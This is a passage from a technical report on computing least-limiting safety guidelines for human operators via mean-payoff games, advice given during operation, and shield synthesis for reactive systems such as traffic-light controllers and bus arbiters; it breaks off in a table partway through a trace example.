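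Suppose a guideline contains all the nominal prohibitions and also forbids work at H1. Together these forbid every input at H1, so the clean-up deletes H1, then R1, then the narrow move at H0. The worker can only open the bench, just as if the guideline had forbidden the narrow layout. But the formula counts only block at H0, and with the arm at the far end the level is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 instead of 1.

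The same trick lowers the level in the crate example. If the guideline forbids everything at H1 and H3 but nothing at H0, the level is 0, even though the worker has lost two of the three layouts and gets no warning about them at H0. A search for the lowest level favours such guidelines. Tumova and Dimarogonas search only among guidelines that contain the nominal prohibitions. This excludes the guideline with level 0, but their method, followed literally, would still select a guideline with level 0.5 over one with level 1.

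The fix is to count an input that leads only to dead ends as forbidden in the state where the operator would choose it. Both trick guidelines then have two forbidden inputs at H0 and a level of 1, the same as the honest version. The extra condition about dead ends, which requires that the operator always have a permitted input, rules out both tricks.

The other fault is in Lemma 3, according to which a guideline that omits any of the nominal prohibitions is either not good or at least as limiting as the nominal guideline. The two-item list in the table is a counterexample. It forbids only block and narrow at H0, and omits all the hard advice at H1, H2near and H3. The list is still good, because the arm can always go to the far end, and the list's level is 1, below the nominal guideline's 2. This counterexample involves no dead ends, so the repaired way of counting does not fix the lemma.

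The proof overlooks that a guideline can have a lower level because the play never reaches the states where the advice is missing. In the workshop, for example, the play never reaches H1 once the worker has agreed not to choose the narrow layout. The proof assumes that a less limiting guideline must allow a safe play in which the operator uses one of the omitted inputs. Those inputs lead into the losing set, so no such play exists, and the proof concludes that no less limiting guideline exists either.

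Tumova and Dimarogonas need the lemma only to show that some least-limiting guideline contains all the hard advice. This still holds with the repaired way of counting. When a controller strategy keeps a good guideline safe, the guideline must already forbid all inputs that lead into the losing set at every operator state the play can reach, because the operator could otherwise choose one and cause an accident. Any missing hard advice is therefore at states the play never reaches. Adding it changes neither the possible plays nor the number of forbidden inputs along them, so the level does not rise. For example, the two-item list becomes the nominal guideline with narrow also forbidden, and its level remains 1.

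## Computing the least-limiting guideline

At least one least-limiting guideline contains all the hard advice, so the designer only has to decide which soft advice to add. Tumova and Dimarogonas try every combination and solve a separate *mean-payoff game*, a game about a long-run average, for each one. This works for a small workshop but soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional input. A technique from 2011 replaces these games with a single one, so the answer can be found in polynomial time.

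### Games about a long-run average

In a mean-payoff game, two players push a token around a graph, as in the arena, but there is no unsafe state to avoid. Instead, every move has a weight, usually a whole number. One player wants the average weight per move to be high in the long run, and the other wants it to be low. A strategy σ of the first player secures the average

ν(σ) = inf over τ of liminf (as n → ∞) of (1/n) · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

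Here τ ranges over the opponent's strategies, and w₁, w₂, … are the weights of the moves the two strategies produce. The *value* of the game is the highest average the first player can secure. The formula mirrors the one for the level of limitation, so a controller that should keep the number of forbidden inputs low can take the first player's role if each forbidden input counts as −1.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1979 that both players in such a game have optimal memoryless strategies. If both players use memoryless strategies, the token eventually returns to a state it has visited before and then repeats the same loop forever. The long-run average is the average weight on that loop. The value is therefore a fraction whose denominator is at most the number of states, and a computer could in principle find it by comparing finitely many pairs of strategies.

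Their proof uses a shorter game that ends as soon as the token revisits a state, and whose result is the average weight on the loop just closed. A player who can secure an average of v there can also secure it in the infinite game, by playing on after each loop closes as if the loop had never happened. The play then consists of loops that average at least v, plus a remainder with fewer moves than the graph has states, which has no effect on the long-run average. A further argument shows that the players don't need even this much memory.

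For the workshop, the theorem means that once a guideline is in place, one of the rules "always near" and "always far" is the best the arm can do. A more elaborate rule, such as alternating between the two ends of the bench, cannot lower the level further.

### The search procedure of 2015

The procedure of Tumova and Dimarogonas has four steps:

1. Compute the nominal guideline with Algorithm 1. If the start state is in the losing set, stop, because no good guideline exists.
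2. List every guideline that contains the nominal one, and keep those that are good.
3. Turn each of these candidates into a mean-payoff game and solve it. The solution gives the candidate's level of limitation and a memoryless controller strategy that achieves it.
4. Choose a candidate with the lowest level, together with its controller strategy.

In the third step, each controller move into an operator state s gets the weight −|α(s)|, where |α(s)| is the number of inputs that the candidate α forbids in s. Operator moves get the weight 0. Every candidate contains the hard advice and the clean-up removes all dead ends, so every remaining play is safe. The games therefore need no safety condition, and the controller can use all its choices to improve the average weight.

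In the workshop, the nominal guideline permits six inputs: narrow and open at H0, work at H1, work at H2near, and work and rest at H2far. A candidate may forbid any of these as well, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. By the printed definition, 37 of them are good, but 28 of the 37 forbid every input in some state outside the losing set. Among the 28 are the guidelines that reach a level of 0.5 through the trick with H1. The designer can discard all 28, because openly forbidding the operator's moves into such a state, or having the controller avoid it, has the same effect. Nine candidates remain:

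| Permitted at H0 | Permitted at H2far | Number of candidates | Level of limitation | Value of the mean-payoff game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| narrow and open | work, rest or both | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| only narrow | work, rest or both | 3 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| only open | work and rest | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| only open | only work or only rest | 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 |

The best candidate is the nominal guideline with the narrow layout also forbidden, and its level is 1. Also forbidding work or rest at H2far only adds to the burden.

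The last two columns show a small error in the 2015 paper. The proof of Lemma 4 equates the value of the mean-payoff game with the level of limitation, but the level is −2 times the value. The minus sign comes from the negative weights. The factor of 2 arises because the game's value averages over all moves, including the operator's, which have weight zero, while the level averages over operator turns only. The error is harmless because it affects all candidates equally and changes neither their order nor the controller's best strategy.

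The length of the list is a more serious problem. Even a workshop with ten operator states and five permitted inputs in each has 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion, although Tumova and Dimarogonas write that they generate the candidates "efficiently". The procedure is still enough to prove their claim that a computer can always solve the problem in finite time.

Starting with the nominal guideline and adding one piece of soft advice at a time, for as long as the level falls, can miss the best guideline. Suppose the worker could leave the gap on either the left or the right, and both layouts led to a state with three forbidden inputs. The nominal guideline would still have a level of (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Forbidding only one gap would raise the level to (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, because the worker could still choose the other. Forbidding both would lower it to (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, but the search would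 stop at the nominal guideline because neither prohibition lowers the level on its own.

### Paying for blocked moves

The 2011 paper by Bouyer and colleagues, which measures a controller's strategy by the average penalty for the moves it blocks, also gives a better method of computation. The blocking player, who incurs these penalties, allows one or more moves in each of its own states, and the opponent picks one of them.

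One can turn such a game into an ordinary mean-payoff game by treating each set of open moves as a single move. The blocking player picks a set, and the opponent picks a move from it. The penalties for the blocked moves become the (negative) weight of the blocking player's choice. A state with d moves has 2ᵈ − 1 non-empty sets, so the new game grows exponentially with the number of moves per state.

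This simple translation considers each state separately, so it has far fewer sets to consider than a list of whole guidelines would have entries. With ten operator states and five permitted inputs in each, it considers 31 non-empty sets of inputs per state, or 310 in total. A list of all guidelines that leave at least one input in every state would have 31¹⁰ entries, about 820 trillion. The simple translation becomes impractical only when individual states have many inputs. A state with 20 permitted inputs has more than a million sets.

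To avoid this growth, Bouyer and colleagues have the blocking player decide about one move at a time:

1. *Choose*: the blocking player looks at the next move on the list and decides whether to allow or block it.
2. *Block*: if the player blocks the move, it pays the penalty, and the game goes on to the next move on the list.
3. *Allow*: if the player allows the move, the opponent either adopts it as a provisional choice or keeps the one adopted earlier.
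4. At the end of the list, the token follows the opponent's provisional choice.

The opponent must adopt the first move that the blocking player allows, and the blocking player cannot block every move on the list. A position in the new game consists only of the current state, the place in the list, the provisional choice and which step comes next. A state with 20 moves therefore needs fewer than 1,300 positions instead of a million sets.

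This order of play doesn't disadvantage the opponent, even though they have to respond to each allowed move before knowing which others will follow. They can always keep the move that is worst for the blocking player so far, and exchange it if a worse one comes up. At the end, they hold the worst of all the allowed moves, just as if they had seen the whole set from the start. The blocking player therefore can't gain anything from seeing the provisional choices.

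States with more moves take longer to work through, which would distort an average per move, so the shorter lists must be padded with idle moves until every state has the same number of moves, ℓ. The average per move in the new game is then the true average penalty per state divided by ℓ.

### A single game for the guideline problem

The guideline problem is a special case of such a game. This connection and the polynomial-time method that follows from it are derived in this report, not taken from a published theorem. Tumova and Dimarogonas do not use penalty games, and the 2011 paper predates guidelines by four years.

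The designer takes the role of the blocking player in *every* state outside the losing set, the operator's states included. The opponent picks from whatever the designer leaves open. The penalties are as follows:

- Blocking a controller move costs nothing. The designer can therefore block all but one, which amounts to choosing the controller's move.
- Blocking an operator input costs 1. The inputs that remain open are the ones the guideline permits.
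- Operator inputs that lead into the losing set are blocked from the start, at the usual cost of 1 each per visit. Controller moves into the losing set simply disappear from the graph.

The games in the 2011 paper have at most one arrow between any two states. If several inputs lead from one state to the same next state, as work and rest do at H2far, they become a single arrow whose penalty is the number of inputs. Merging them rules out no useful guideline, because forbidding only some of them adds to the penalty without changing where the operator can go next.

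Every guideline, combined with a controller strategy, is a strategy for the designer in this game, and its average penalty per operator turn equals the average used in the level of limitation. Conversely, in the translation with one move for each set, the designer has an optimal strategy that always picks the same set in the same state, by the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. This strategy consists of a guideline and a memoryless controller strategy, so the lowest average penalty is the level of a least-limiting guideline. In the version with one decision at a time, a controller turn and the operator turn after it take 2ℓ moves in total, so the level is 2ℓ times the average penalty per move.

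By definition, a guideline's advice depends only on the current state. Varying the advice, for instance by forbidding the narrow layout only in every second round, would not restrict the worker less than the best fixed guideline, as measured by the worst-case average penalty. This is because the designer in the penalty game is free to vary the advice, but a memoryless strategy is optimal.

### Solving the game in polynomial time

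Zwick and Paterson's *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* describes an algorithm that is fast enough when the weights are small. It computes the best total that the first player can secure in one move, then two, then three, and so on. It finds each new total from the previous ones by looking once at every arrow. Dividing the total by the number of moves approximates the value, and because the value is a fraction with a small denominator, a close enough approximation identifies it exactly. For a graph with n states, m arrows and weights of size at most W, about 4n³W moves are enough, so the running time is at most proportional to n³mW.

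Computer scientists call such a running time *pseudo-polynomial* because it grows with the values of the weights, not just with their number of digits. It can be very slow when the weights are large. In the guideline problem, however, no penalty exceeds the number of inputs in a single operator state, and the arena lists all of these inputs. The running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the arena.

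The algorithm that Bouyer and colleagues give for their own games leads to the same conclusion. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the graph and the largest penalty, and exponential only in the number of *priorities*, which are labels for expressing more complicated goals. Once the losing set is removed, the guideline problem needs only one priority.

In the workshop, one can do the calculation by hand, since every round starts again at R0. The designer has three options at H0:

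| Left open at H0 | Forbidden inputs in the worst round |
|---|---|
| narrow and open | 1 at H0 and 3 at H1, together 4 |
| only narrow | 2 at H0 and 3 at H1, together 5 |
| only open | 2 at H0 and none at H2far, together 2 |

The best total is 2 for one round, 4 for two rounds and 2n for n rounds. Since n rounds contain 2n operator turns, the level is 1, which matches the result from the list of nine candidates.

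A program that calculates such totals doesn't have to build the larger graph with its separate decisions. The operator may pick the worst destination that is still open, so blocking one destination while leaving a worse one open is a waste. In each state, the program can sort the destinations from worst to best and compare only blocking none, the worst one, the worst two and so on. A state with 20 destinations then has 20 options to compare instead of about a million.

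### Recovering the guideline

The solution gives the lowest possible level, but the designer also needs the list of prohibitions. A program can find it by going through the inputs that the nominal guideline permits, one at a time. For each input, it requires the guideline to permit that input and solves the game again. If the lowest level stays the same, the input remains permitted for good. If the level rises, every best guideline that agrees with the earlier decisions must forbid the input, so the program forbids it for good.

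This method leaves all later decisions open while it tests an input, unlike the shortcut that fails with the left and right gaps. In that example, the first solution gives a level of 1.5. If the left gap must stay permitted, the best level is 2, so the program forbids the left gap. With the left gap forbidden and the right one permitted, the best level is 2.5, so the program forbids the right gap too.

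In the ten-state workshop, the method computes one solution to find the level, which is 1, and at most six more to test the inputs. If narrow must stay permitted, the level rises to 2. It stays at 1 if open, or any of the four inputs at H1, H2near and H2far, must stay permitted. The resulting guideline is the nominal one with narrow also forbidden.

The resulting guideline contains no superfluous soft advice, because dropping one or more of its soft prohibitions would raise its level. When the program decided on the earliest of the dropped prohibitions, it tested permitting the input instead, with the same earlier decisions in place, and found that every way of completing the guideline had a higher level. Without this check, a least-limiting guideline could still forbid harmless inputs in states that the play never reaches or visits only a few times, since prohibitions there do not affect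 the level.

### How hard mean-payoff games are

The guideline problem is easy when the weights are small, but a designer may want to give prohibitions very different weights, such as the seconds of work lost to each one. If the largest weight is a million, the running-time bound for Zwick and Paterson's algorithm is a million times higher than with a weight of 1, although the number has only seven digits. For decades, researchers did not know whether a faster algorithm existed for large weights.

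The question was unusual because solutions are easy to check. Zwick and Paterson note that deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold belongs to both NP and coNP. NP contains yes-or-no problems where a short certificate can prove every "yes", and coNP contains those where one can prove every "no". The certificate here is a memoryless strategy, which fixes one player's moves so that a computer can quickly find the loop that is best for the other player.

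The workshop has simple certificates of both kinds. A level of 1 is possible because the guideline can forbid narrow in addition to the hard advice, and the arm can go to the far end. Every loop then has two forbidden inputs in two operator turns. The worker can rule out any lower level by choosing narrow whenever the guideline permits it. If the guideline permits narrow, each round has at least four forbidden inputs, and if it doesn't, H0 already has two.

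A problem in both classes is unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, since that would make the two classes equal, which few researchers expect. Yet for a long time the best algorithms for large weights were randomised ones whose running time grows roughly like 2^√(n log n), which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. In 2017 researchers found a much faster method for parity games, which can be translated into mean-payoff games, but its techniques did not carry over to mean-payoff games themselves.

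Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 with AI solutions to 372 open problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues selected results from this release, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. A quasipolynomial running time grows like n to the power of log n, or of some fixed power of log n. For n = 1,000, n to the power of log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. The input length counts each weight by its number of digits, so a weight of a million is no longer a serious obstacle.

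In November, OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial methods, such as the ellipsoid method, need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

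This result alone does not give a polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games. Sven Schewe showed in 2009 how to turn such a game into a linear program, but its coefficients can have exponentially many digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm would solve the program in polynomially many operations, but writing down the coefficients could take exponential time.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, chance decides some of the moves, and both players see everything that happens. Zwick and Paterson had already shown how to translate mean-payoff games in polynomial time into simple stochastic games, which are a type of these games. Together, the two results give a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games with weights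 of any size. A designer can therefore weight each prohibition by the seconds it adds or the money it costs and still compute a least-limiting guideline in polynomial time.

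## Giving advice during operation

A worker at the bench needs advice about the current situation, not the whole guideline at once, and may ignore some of that advice. Tumova and Dimarogonas therefore add a procedure that gives advice while the system runs. It replaces the guideline when the operator ignores soft advice and stops the system when the operator ignores hard advice.

### The procedure

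Before work begins, the designer computes a least-limiting guideline that contains all the hard advice, together with the best memoryless controller strategy for it. The system then runs as follows:

1. The controller makes the move that its strategy prescribes for the current state.
2. The system shows the operator which inputs to avoid in the new state.
3. The operator chooses any available input, including one the advice warns against.
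4. If the operator has followed the advice, the play continues from step 1 with the same guideline.
5. If the operator has ignored soft advice, the system switches to the best remaining guideline without that advice, and to the controller strategy for it. The play then continues from step 1.
6. If the operator has ignored hard advice, the system stops immediately, because nothing can assure safety any more.

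The printed definition in step 5 contains a slip. Tumova and Dimarogonas describe the replacement as a guideline without the ignored advice, but their formula takes the lowest level among all good guidelines whose prohibitions include the hard advice and are a subset of the current ones. The current guideline qualifies because every set is a subset of itself. It already has the lowest level, so the system could keep it forever. The definition must therefore exclude every guideline that still contains the ignored advice. At least the nominal guideline always remains, because it has no soft advice.

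In an example by Tumova and Dimarogonas, the advice works as intended. The operator has three possible inputs on the first turn. One leads to an accident, and hard advice forbids it. Another leads to a loop with two forbidden inputs on every operator turn, and soft advice warns against it. The third leads to a loop with no forbidden inputs. If the operator ignores the soft advice, the system switches to the nominal guideline, and the level rises from 0 to 2.

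In that example, the play never returns to the first turn, so the operator would see the same advice afterwards with or without the switch. The choice between switching and repeating the advice matters only when the same situation recurs, as it does in every round of the workshop.

### Why switching is safe and comes to an end

Each switch removes at least one soft prohibition and adds none, so the number of switches cannot exceed the number of soft prohibitions in the first guideline. In the workshop, that limit is one. A switch never lowers the level, because it leaves fewer guidelines to choose from.

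All these guidelines contain the hard advice, so an operator who follows it never moves the play into the losing set, however much soft advice they ignore. The controller must also keep the play out of the losing set, so it needs a strategy for every state outside that set, including those the operator can reach only by ignoring soft advice. If the arm's program covered only the states a fully compliant worker visits, it would have no instructions once the worker ignored soft advice and reached another state. With a complete program, the play stays safe no matter when the guideline changes, because each move on its own keeps it out of the losing set.

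### Two weaknesses in the choice of replacement

The replacement must be a subset of the current guideline, so the system can drop soft advice but not add any. Suppose the worker at H1 could also tidy the bench, which would give the operator one more turn, with seven forbidden inputs, before the round ends. The first guideline does not need to mention tidying, because a worker who avoids the narrow layout never reaches H1.

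After a lapse, the nominal guideline is the only replacement. A worker who then goes narrow and tidies in every round encounters 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 forbidden inputs in three turns, or about 3.7 per turn. New soft advice against tidying would lower the worst-case average to (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 per turn.

The designer can avoid this by solving the penalty game again after each lapse, requiring that every input the operator has used against advice stay permitted. The method for recovering the guideline already does the same kind of calculation when it tests an input. The number of switches is still limited, because an input cannot return to the list once the operator has used it against advice. In the original workshop, the limit is six, the number of inputs that the nominal guideline permits.

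The other weakness is that Tumova and Dimarogonas rank the replacements by their level from the initial state, although the play has already reached a later state. Suppose the worker could leave the bench for good and start packing. Once the narrow layout is permitted, staying at the bench has a worst case of 2. Two guidelines that differ only in their advice on packing then both have a level of 2, even if one averages no forbidden inputs in the packing area and the other averages one. If the worker is already packing, only this difference matters, so the ranking should use the level from the current state.

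### A narrow gap against the advice

In the original workshop, the worker at H0 sees hard advice not to block the arm's path and soft advice not to leave only a narrow gap. If the worker leaves the gap anyway, the system switches to the nominal guideline, the only one left. At H1 the worker sees the hard advice against reaching, leaning and pushing, keeps working, and the round ends safely at R0. From then on, the only advice at H0 is not to block the arm's path, and the worst-case average is 2.

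The system could instead keep the old guideline and show the soft advice again in the next round. This is equally safe, because the hard advice is the same and the arm has only one move at R1. The round with the lapse has five forbidden inputs, two at H0 and three at H1, and every round with an open bench has two. After n rounds with a single lapse, the average is 1 + 1.5/n, which is 1.05 after 30 rounds and approaches 1 as n grows. But if the worker leaves a narrow gap in every round, the average is 2.5.

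Here are the long-run averages for three kinds of worker, assuming that the arm always uses the far end:

| Worker's habit after the first lapse | Switch to the nominal guideline | Keep the old guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Open in every round | 0.5 | 1 |
| Narrow in half the rounds | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Narrow in every round | 2 | 2.5 |

If the worker's habit stays the same, keeping the old guideline always adds 0.5 to the average burden, because it forbids one more input at H0 in every round. So repeating the advice can reduce the burden only if it changes what the worker does.

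Without the soft advice, the average is again 0.5 + 1.5p, where p is the share of narrow rounds. If the advice lowers that share to q, the average is 1 + 1.5q, so repeating the advice is better only if q is below p − 1/3. For a worker who would otherwise leave a narrow gap in 80% of rounds, the advice must lower that share to below about 47%.

A designer who cares about the worst case faces a different choice. The level of 2 after the switch holds for every worker who follows the hard advice. The level of 1 under the old guideline holds only if the worker also follows the soft advice from now on, and this worker has just ignored it.

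### A slip or a preference

If the system switches after a single lapse, it treats the lapse as a lasting preference. This spares a worker who needs the gap for a half-finished part from seeing the same unwelcome message in every round, but a worker who merely overlooked the screen loses the advice for good. Repeating the advice treats the lapse as a slip, which gives the second worker another chance to follow it but keeps showing the first an unwelcome message. The arena contains no information about why the worker left the gap, so the designer has to decide how to interpret the lapse.

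As a compromise, the system could count lapses, dropping the soft advice once the worker has left a narrow gap in, say, three of the last five rounds and restoring it after a long run of open rounds. The number of switches would then have no limit, but safety would not suffer because the hard advice never changes. The system could also ask the worker, though this would interrupt them.

Gitelson and colleagues also count lapses, but in their system frequent lapses lead to more advice instead of less. Apart from its warnings about unsafe actions, the robot gives advice only while the lapse rate is above a threshold.

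This makes sense because their robot may be unable to complete its task without the person's cooperation, so repeated lapses are a reason to ask for help. In the workshop, the soft advice is for the worker's own benefit, and a worker who keeps ignoring it may prefer the narrow gap.

The threshold can make a large difference. Gitelson and colleagues tested values from 0 to 0.10 in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where a robot and a human make soup together, with a program playing the human. When the robot's recipe called for three onions and the human's for two, a higher threshold led to more two-onion soups and fewer three-onion soups. At 0.07, the soups were split about evenly between the two recipes. When both had the same recipe, the robot never gave advice, because it could adapt to what the human was doing. Because the human was simulated, these tests don't show how often real people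 would accept being reminded.

### After a hard violation

The instruction to stop after a hard violation is difficult to apply because, in the model, an accident is certain once a hard violation occurs. If the worker reaches into the arm's path at H1, the accident has already happened. If the worker blocks the path with a crate at H0, two moves remain before the accident, but no move by the arm can prevent it.

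If a real arm has an emergency stop that works in time, the arena should include the stop as an additional controller move at R3, leading to a safe state where the worker can remove the crate. R3 is then no longer in the losing set, and the hard advice against blocking disappears. If the model omits the stop, using it may still prevent the accident or make it less severe, but the safety proof does not cover this.

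Tumova and Dimarogonas do not discuss what should happen after the stop, such as who may restart the system and from which state. The original guarantee applies again only if the system restarts outside the losing set, for example at R0 with the crate gone. If the machine can intercept the operator's commands, a shield can replace a dangerous command before it takes effect.

### Displays, software and trials

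Tumova and Dimarogonas deliberately leave open how the advice should reach the operator. They list an implementation and a case study as future work, along with extensions to more complex tasks, other measures of restriction and continuous state spaces.

*Assumptions in Synthesis* (Schuppe, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Tumova supervised at the same university, develops methods for computing "least-limiting advice" and communicating it between robots and from robots to people. As in the 2015 work, the guarantees depend on people following the advice. In a related paper by Schuppe and Tumova, teams of robots exchange such advice.

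Schuppe built a working tool chain that includes PRISM-games, a program for solving games in which chance can play a part. Schuppe and colleagues used the same program for the advice in their online user study. Of Tumova's later work, this study is the closest to the planned case study. Unlike the 2015 method, the study requires the robot to complete its task in finite time and includes chance in the model.

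Gitelson and colleagues then tested advice with a real robot arm. In their block-placing experiment, a display shows the person which block to remove, for instance one from either of two particular cells. The display suggests an action, whereas a guideline only lists what to avoid. The model has about 7,000 states, and the program took about six seconds to prepare the strategies and advice. For the simulated kitchen, with about 68,000 states, it took around three minutes. In both cases the program finished before operation began, so the person would not have to wait.

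These projects leave the choice between switching and repeating largely untested. Gitelson and colleagues describe the advice of Schuppe and colleagues as static because it is based on a robot strategy computed in advance. The user study therefore does not show whether people prefer a system that withdraws soft advice after a lapse or one that repeats it.

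## How shields correct a reactive system

A shield, unlike a guideline, corrects dangerous commands itself. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for digital hardware, where a circuit issues the commands instead of a person.

The circuit is a *reactive system*, meaning it receives an input and must produce an output at every time step. Engineers would like to prove that such a design always meets its safety properties, but the proof may be too large for a computer, or a supplier may keep the source code secret. Synthesizing a correct design instead requires a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself. A shield has to enforce only a few critical properties, and engineers can compute it without looking inside the design.

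The main example in the paper is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Each road has a red or a green light, and an input signal announces emergency vehicles. The full controller may also handle car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield enforces only three properties:

1. The two roads never have green at the same time.
2. When an emergency vehicle approaches, both roads have red.
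3. Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both have red.

Properties 1 and 2 need no memory. Let p mean that an emergency vehicle is approaching, and let h and f mean that the design gives green to the highway and to the farm road. One possible shield then outputs

h′ = h and not p

f′ = f and not h and not p

This takes three logic gates. Property 3 is harder because the shield has to know which lights were green one step earlier.

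Older enforcement methods stop a program when it breaks a rule, or hold back its outputs until they are known to be safe. A traffic light must show something at every step, so its shield has to correct an error immediately, without knowing what the design will do next.

### Correctness and minimum deviation

*Correctness* requires that the design and the shield together satisfy the properties, whatever the design does. Engineers may leave out properties they have already proved for the design. Since the guarantee does not depend on how the design works, they can modify the design and keep the shield, and a safety authority can certify the small shield instead of the large design.

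A shield that showed red to both roads forever would be correct but useless. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require *minimum deviation*, which means the shield must leave the output unchanged unless a violation has become unavoidable, and then change it as little as possible. Formally, if d measures how far the shield's outputs differ from the design's, and v measures how severely the design violates the properties, then d ≤ v must hold for every sequence of inputs and outputs. If the design makes no mistake, v is 0 and the shield may not change anything. The shield also may not act early as a precaution, because d never decreases, and if the design then avoided the violation, v would stay at 0 and d would exceed it.

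A violation counts as unavoidable once the design's output leads out of the winning region, because some sequence of inputs can then cause a violation whatever the outputs are. In one small specification from the paper, an output that differs from the current input causes no immediate violation, but whether one follows depends only on the next input. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it must correct that first output.

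A shield can therefore achieve no more than the best possible controller. In the ten-state workshop, a shield on the arm's commands can guarantee safety only if the arm can park, and then the shield would have to replace every command to fetch a part with "park".

### Handing control back within k steps

One correction can require another. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the design wrongly switches straight to green for the highway. If the shield keeps the farm road green for one more step, it must deviate from the design again in the next step, because both roads need red before the highway can have green. If it instead gives both roads red immediately, it can follow the design from the next step on.

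When an error occurs, a *k-stabilizing* shield deviates from the design's output for at most k consecutive steps, counting the step of the error. This limit depends on errors being rare enough that no second one occurs during the k-step recovery. If one does, the shield may enter a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer limits how far it deviates from the design.

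For some specifications no finite k is enough, even though a correct design exists. In an example by Bloem and colleagues, a system with two outputs must either produce 1 and 0 forever or keep the first output at 0 forever. If the design starts with 1 and 1, the shield must choose one of these options. The design may then follow the other one forever, so a single error can make the shield deviate from the design forever.

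### The construction

The method turns the requirements into a safety game and solves it in the same way as the workshop's. The construction has five steps:

1. *Find the winning region.* The three traffic-light properties become an automaton with one unsafe state and three safe ones: H (the highway has green), F (the farm road has green) and B (both have red). All three safe states are in the winning region, because red for both roads is always a legal output.
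2. *Build a violation monitor.* This component follows the design's outputs through the automaton. After an error, it considers every state that a correct output could have led to. For example, if the design shows two green lights in state F, a correct output would have been either red for both roads or green for the farm road only. The monitor therefore continues from both B and F until later outputs rule one of them out. It also contains a counter for the k recovery steps.
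3. *Build a deviation monitor.* It has just two states, which record whether the shield's latest output was the same as the design's.
4. *Combine them into a game.* One player chooses the inputs and the design's outputs, and the other chooses the shield's outputs. The shield loses if its own outputs violate a property, or if it deviates when the counter is at zero.
5. *Solve the game.* A winning strategy is a finished shield. If there is none, the program increases k by one and tries again, starting from k = 1.

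If engineers have already proved some properties of the design, another monitor checks that they still hold. If they don't, the shield may behave arbitrarily, and this freedom can make the shield smaller.

The violation monitor reports a second error only if an output fits none of the states it is tracking. Without this rule, a wrong guess after the first error could make the shield treat correct outputs as mistakes. However, the monitor may need a separate state for every *set* of automaton states. If no property has been proved in advance and the automaton has r states, the running time is at most proportional to k² · 2²ʳ · r².

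Step 5 never ends if no finite k works. An appendix to the paper solves this problem with a different game, in which the shield must complete its recovery again and again. Solving that game shows whether a suitable k exists and gives one if it does.

### A traffic light with two bugs

Bloem and colleagues tested the method on a textbook traffic-light controller to which they had added two bugs. If the last car leaves the farm road at a particular moment, the controller switches green directly to the highway. When an emergency vehicle approaches, the controller turns only the highway's light red. The first bug is easy to miss in testing because it needs rare timing, and the second because the farm road's light is usually red anyway.

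Their program produced a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. These are the most interesting steps of the test run, with the highway's light first:

| Step | Emergency vehicle | Possible states before the step | Design's output | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | F | red, green | red, green |
| 7 | no | F | green, red | **red, red** |
| 8 | no | F or B | green, red | green, red |
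| 9 | no | H | green, red | green, red |
| 12 | yes | B | red, green | **red, red** |
| 13 | no | B | red, red | red, red |

At step 7 the design skips the step with two red lights, and the shield inserts it. The monitor cannot yet determine whether the design should have been in F or B. At step 8 the design gives the highway a green light, which is legal from B but not from F, so the monitor rules out F. One step of recovery is always enough here, because after two red lights the shield can copy any legal output.

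A small deviation can still have larger consequences. Another test shielded an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection on a chip. The arbiter miscounted the transfers in a four-part burst and signaled the start of the next burst too early. The shield suppressed the start signal, changing one output in one step. But the arbiter's internal state did not reflect this change, so the arbiter waited for the suppressed burst to finish before it started another.

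### Sizes and synthesis times

After optimization, the traffic-light shield consisted of 5 one-bit memory cells and 41 logic gates. For the arbiter, which follows ARM's AMBA standard, Bloem and colleagues tried nine increasingly demanding sets of properties on a laptop processor. Six runs succeeded, and three did not finish within an hour. A selection:

| Properties enforced | Automaton states | Inputs and outputs | Smallest k | Time |
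|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 7.8 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 7 | 2 | 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 10 | not found | over 3,600 s |

Synthesis time depends on more than the number of states. In a third set of experiments, based on ten common specification patterns, a property requiring a certain event within 256 steps had 259 states but took only 33 seconds. For a more complicated pattern, raising the time limit from 12 to 16 steps increased synthesis time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and shield size from about 2,900 to 13,100 gates.

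Bloem and colleagues argue that the time-outs matter little in practice because a system's critical properties are usually few and simple. That is plausible for rules such as "never two green lights", but the arbiter shows that even a handful of properties about sequences of events can cause a time-out.

### When a second error comes too soon

If a second error occurs during recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode that it cannot leave. Its outputs remain safe, but they may never follow the design again, so the shield can permanently lose minimum deviation.

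In 2016, Wu, Zeng and Wang, in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error*, demonstrated this with a specification for one input and two outputs. The best shield by the 2015 method was 2-stabilizing. In their trace, the design makes errors at steps 3 and 4 and is correct from step 5 on:

| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
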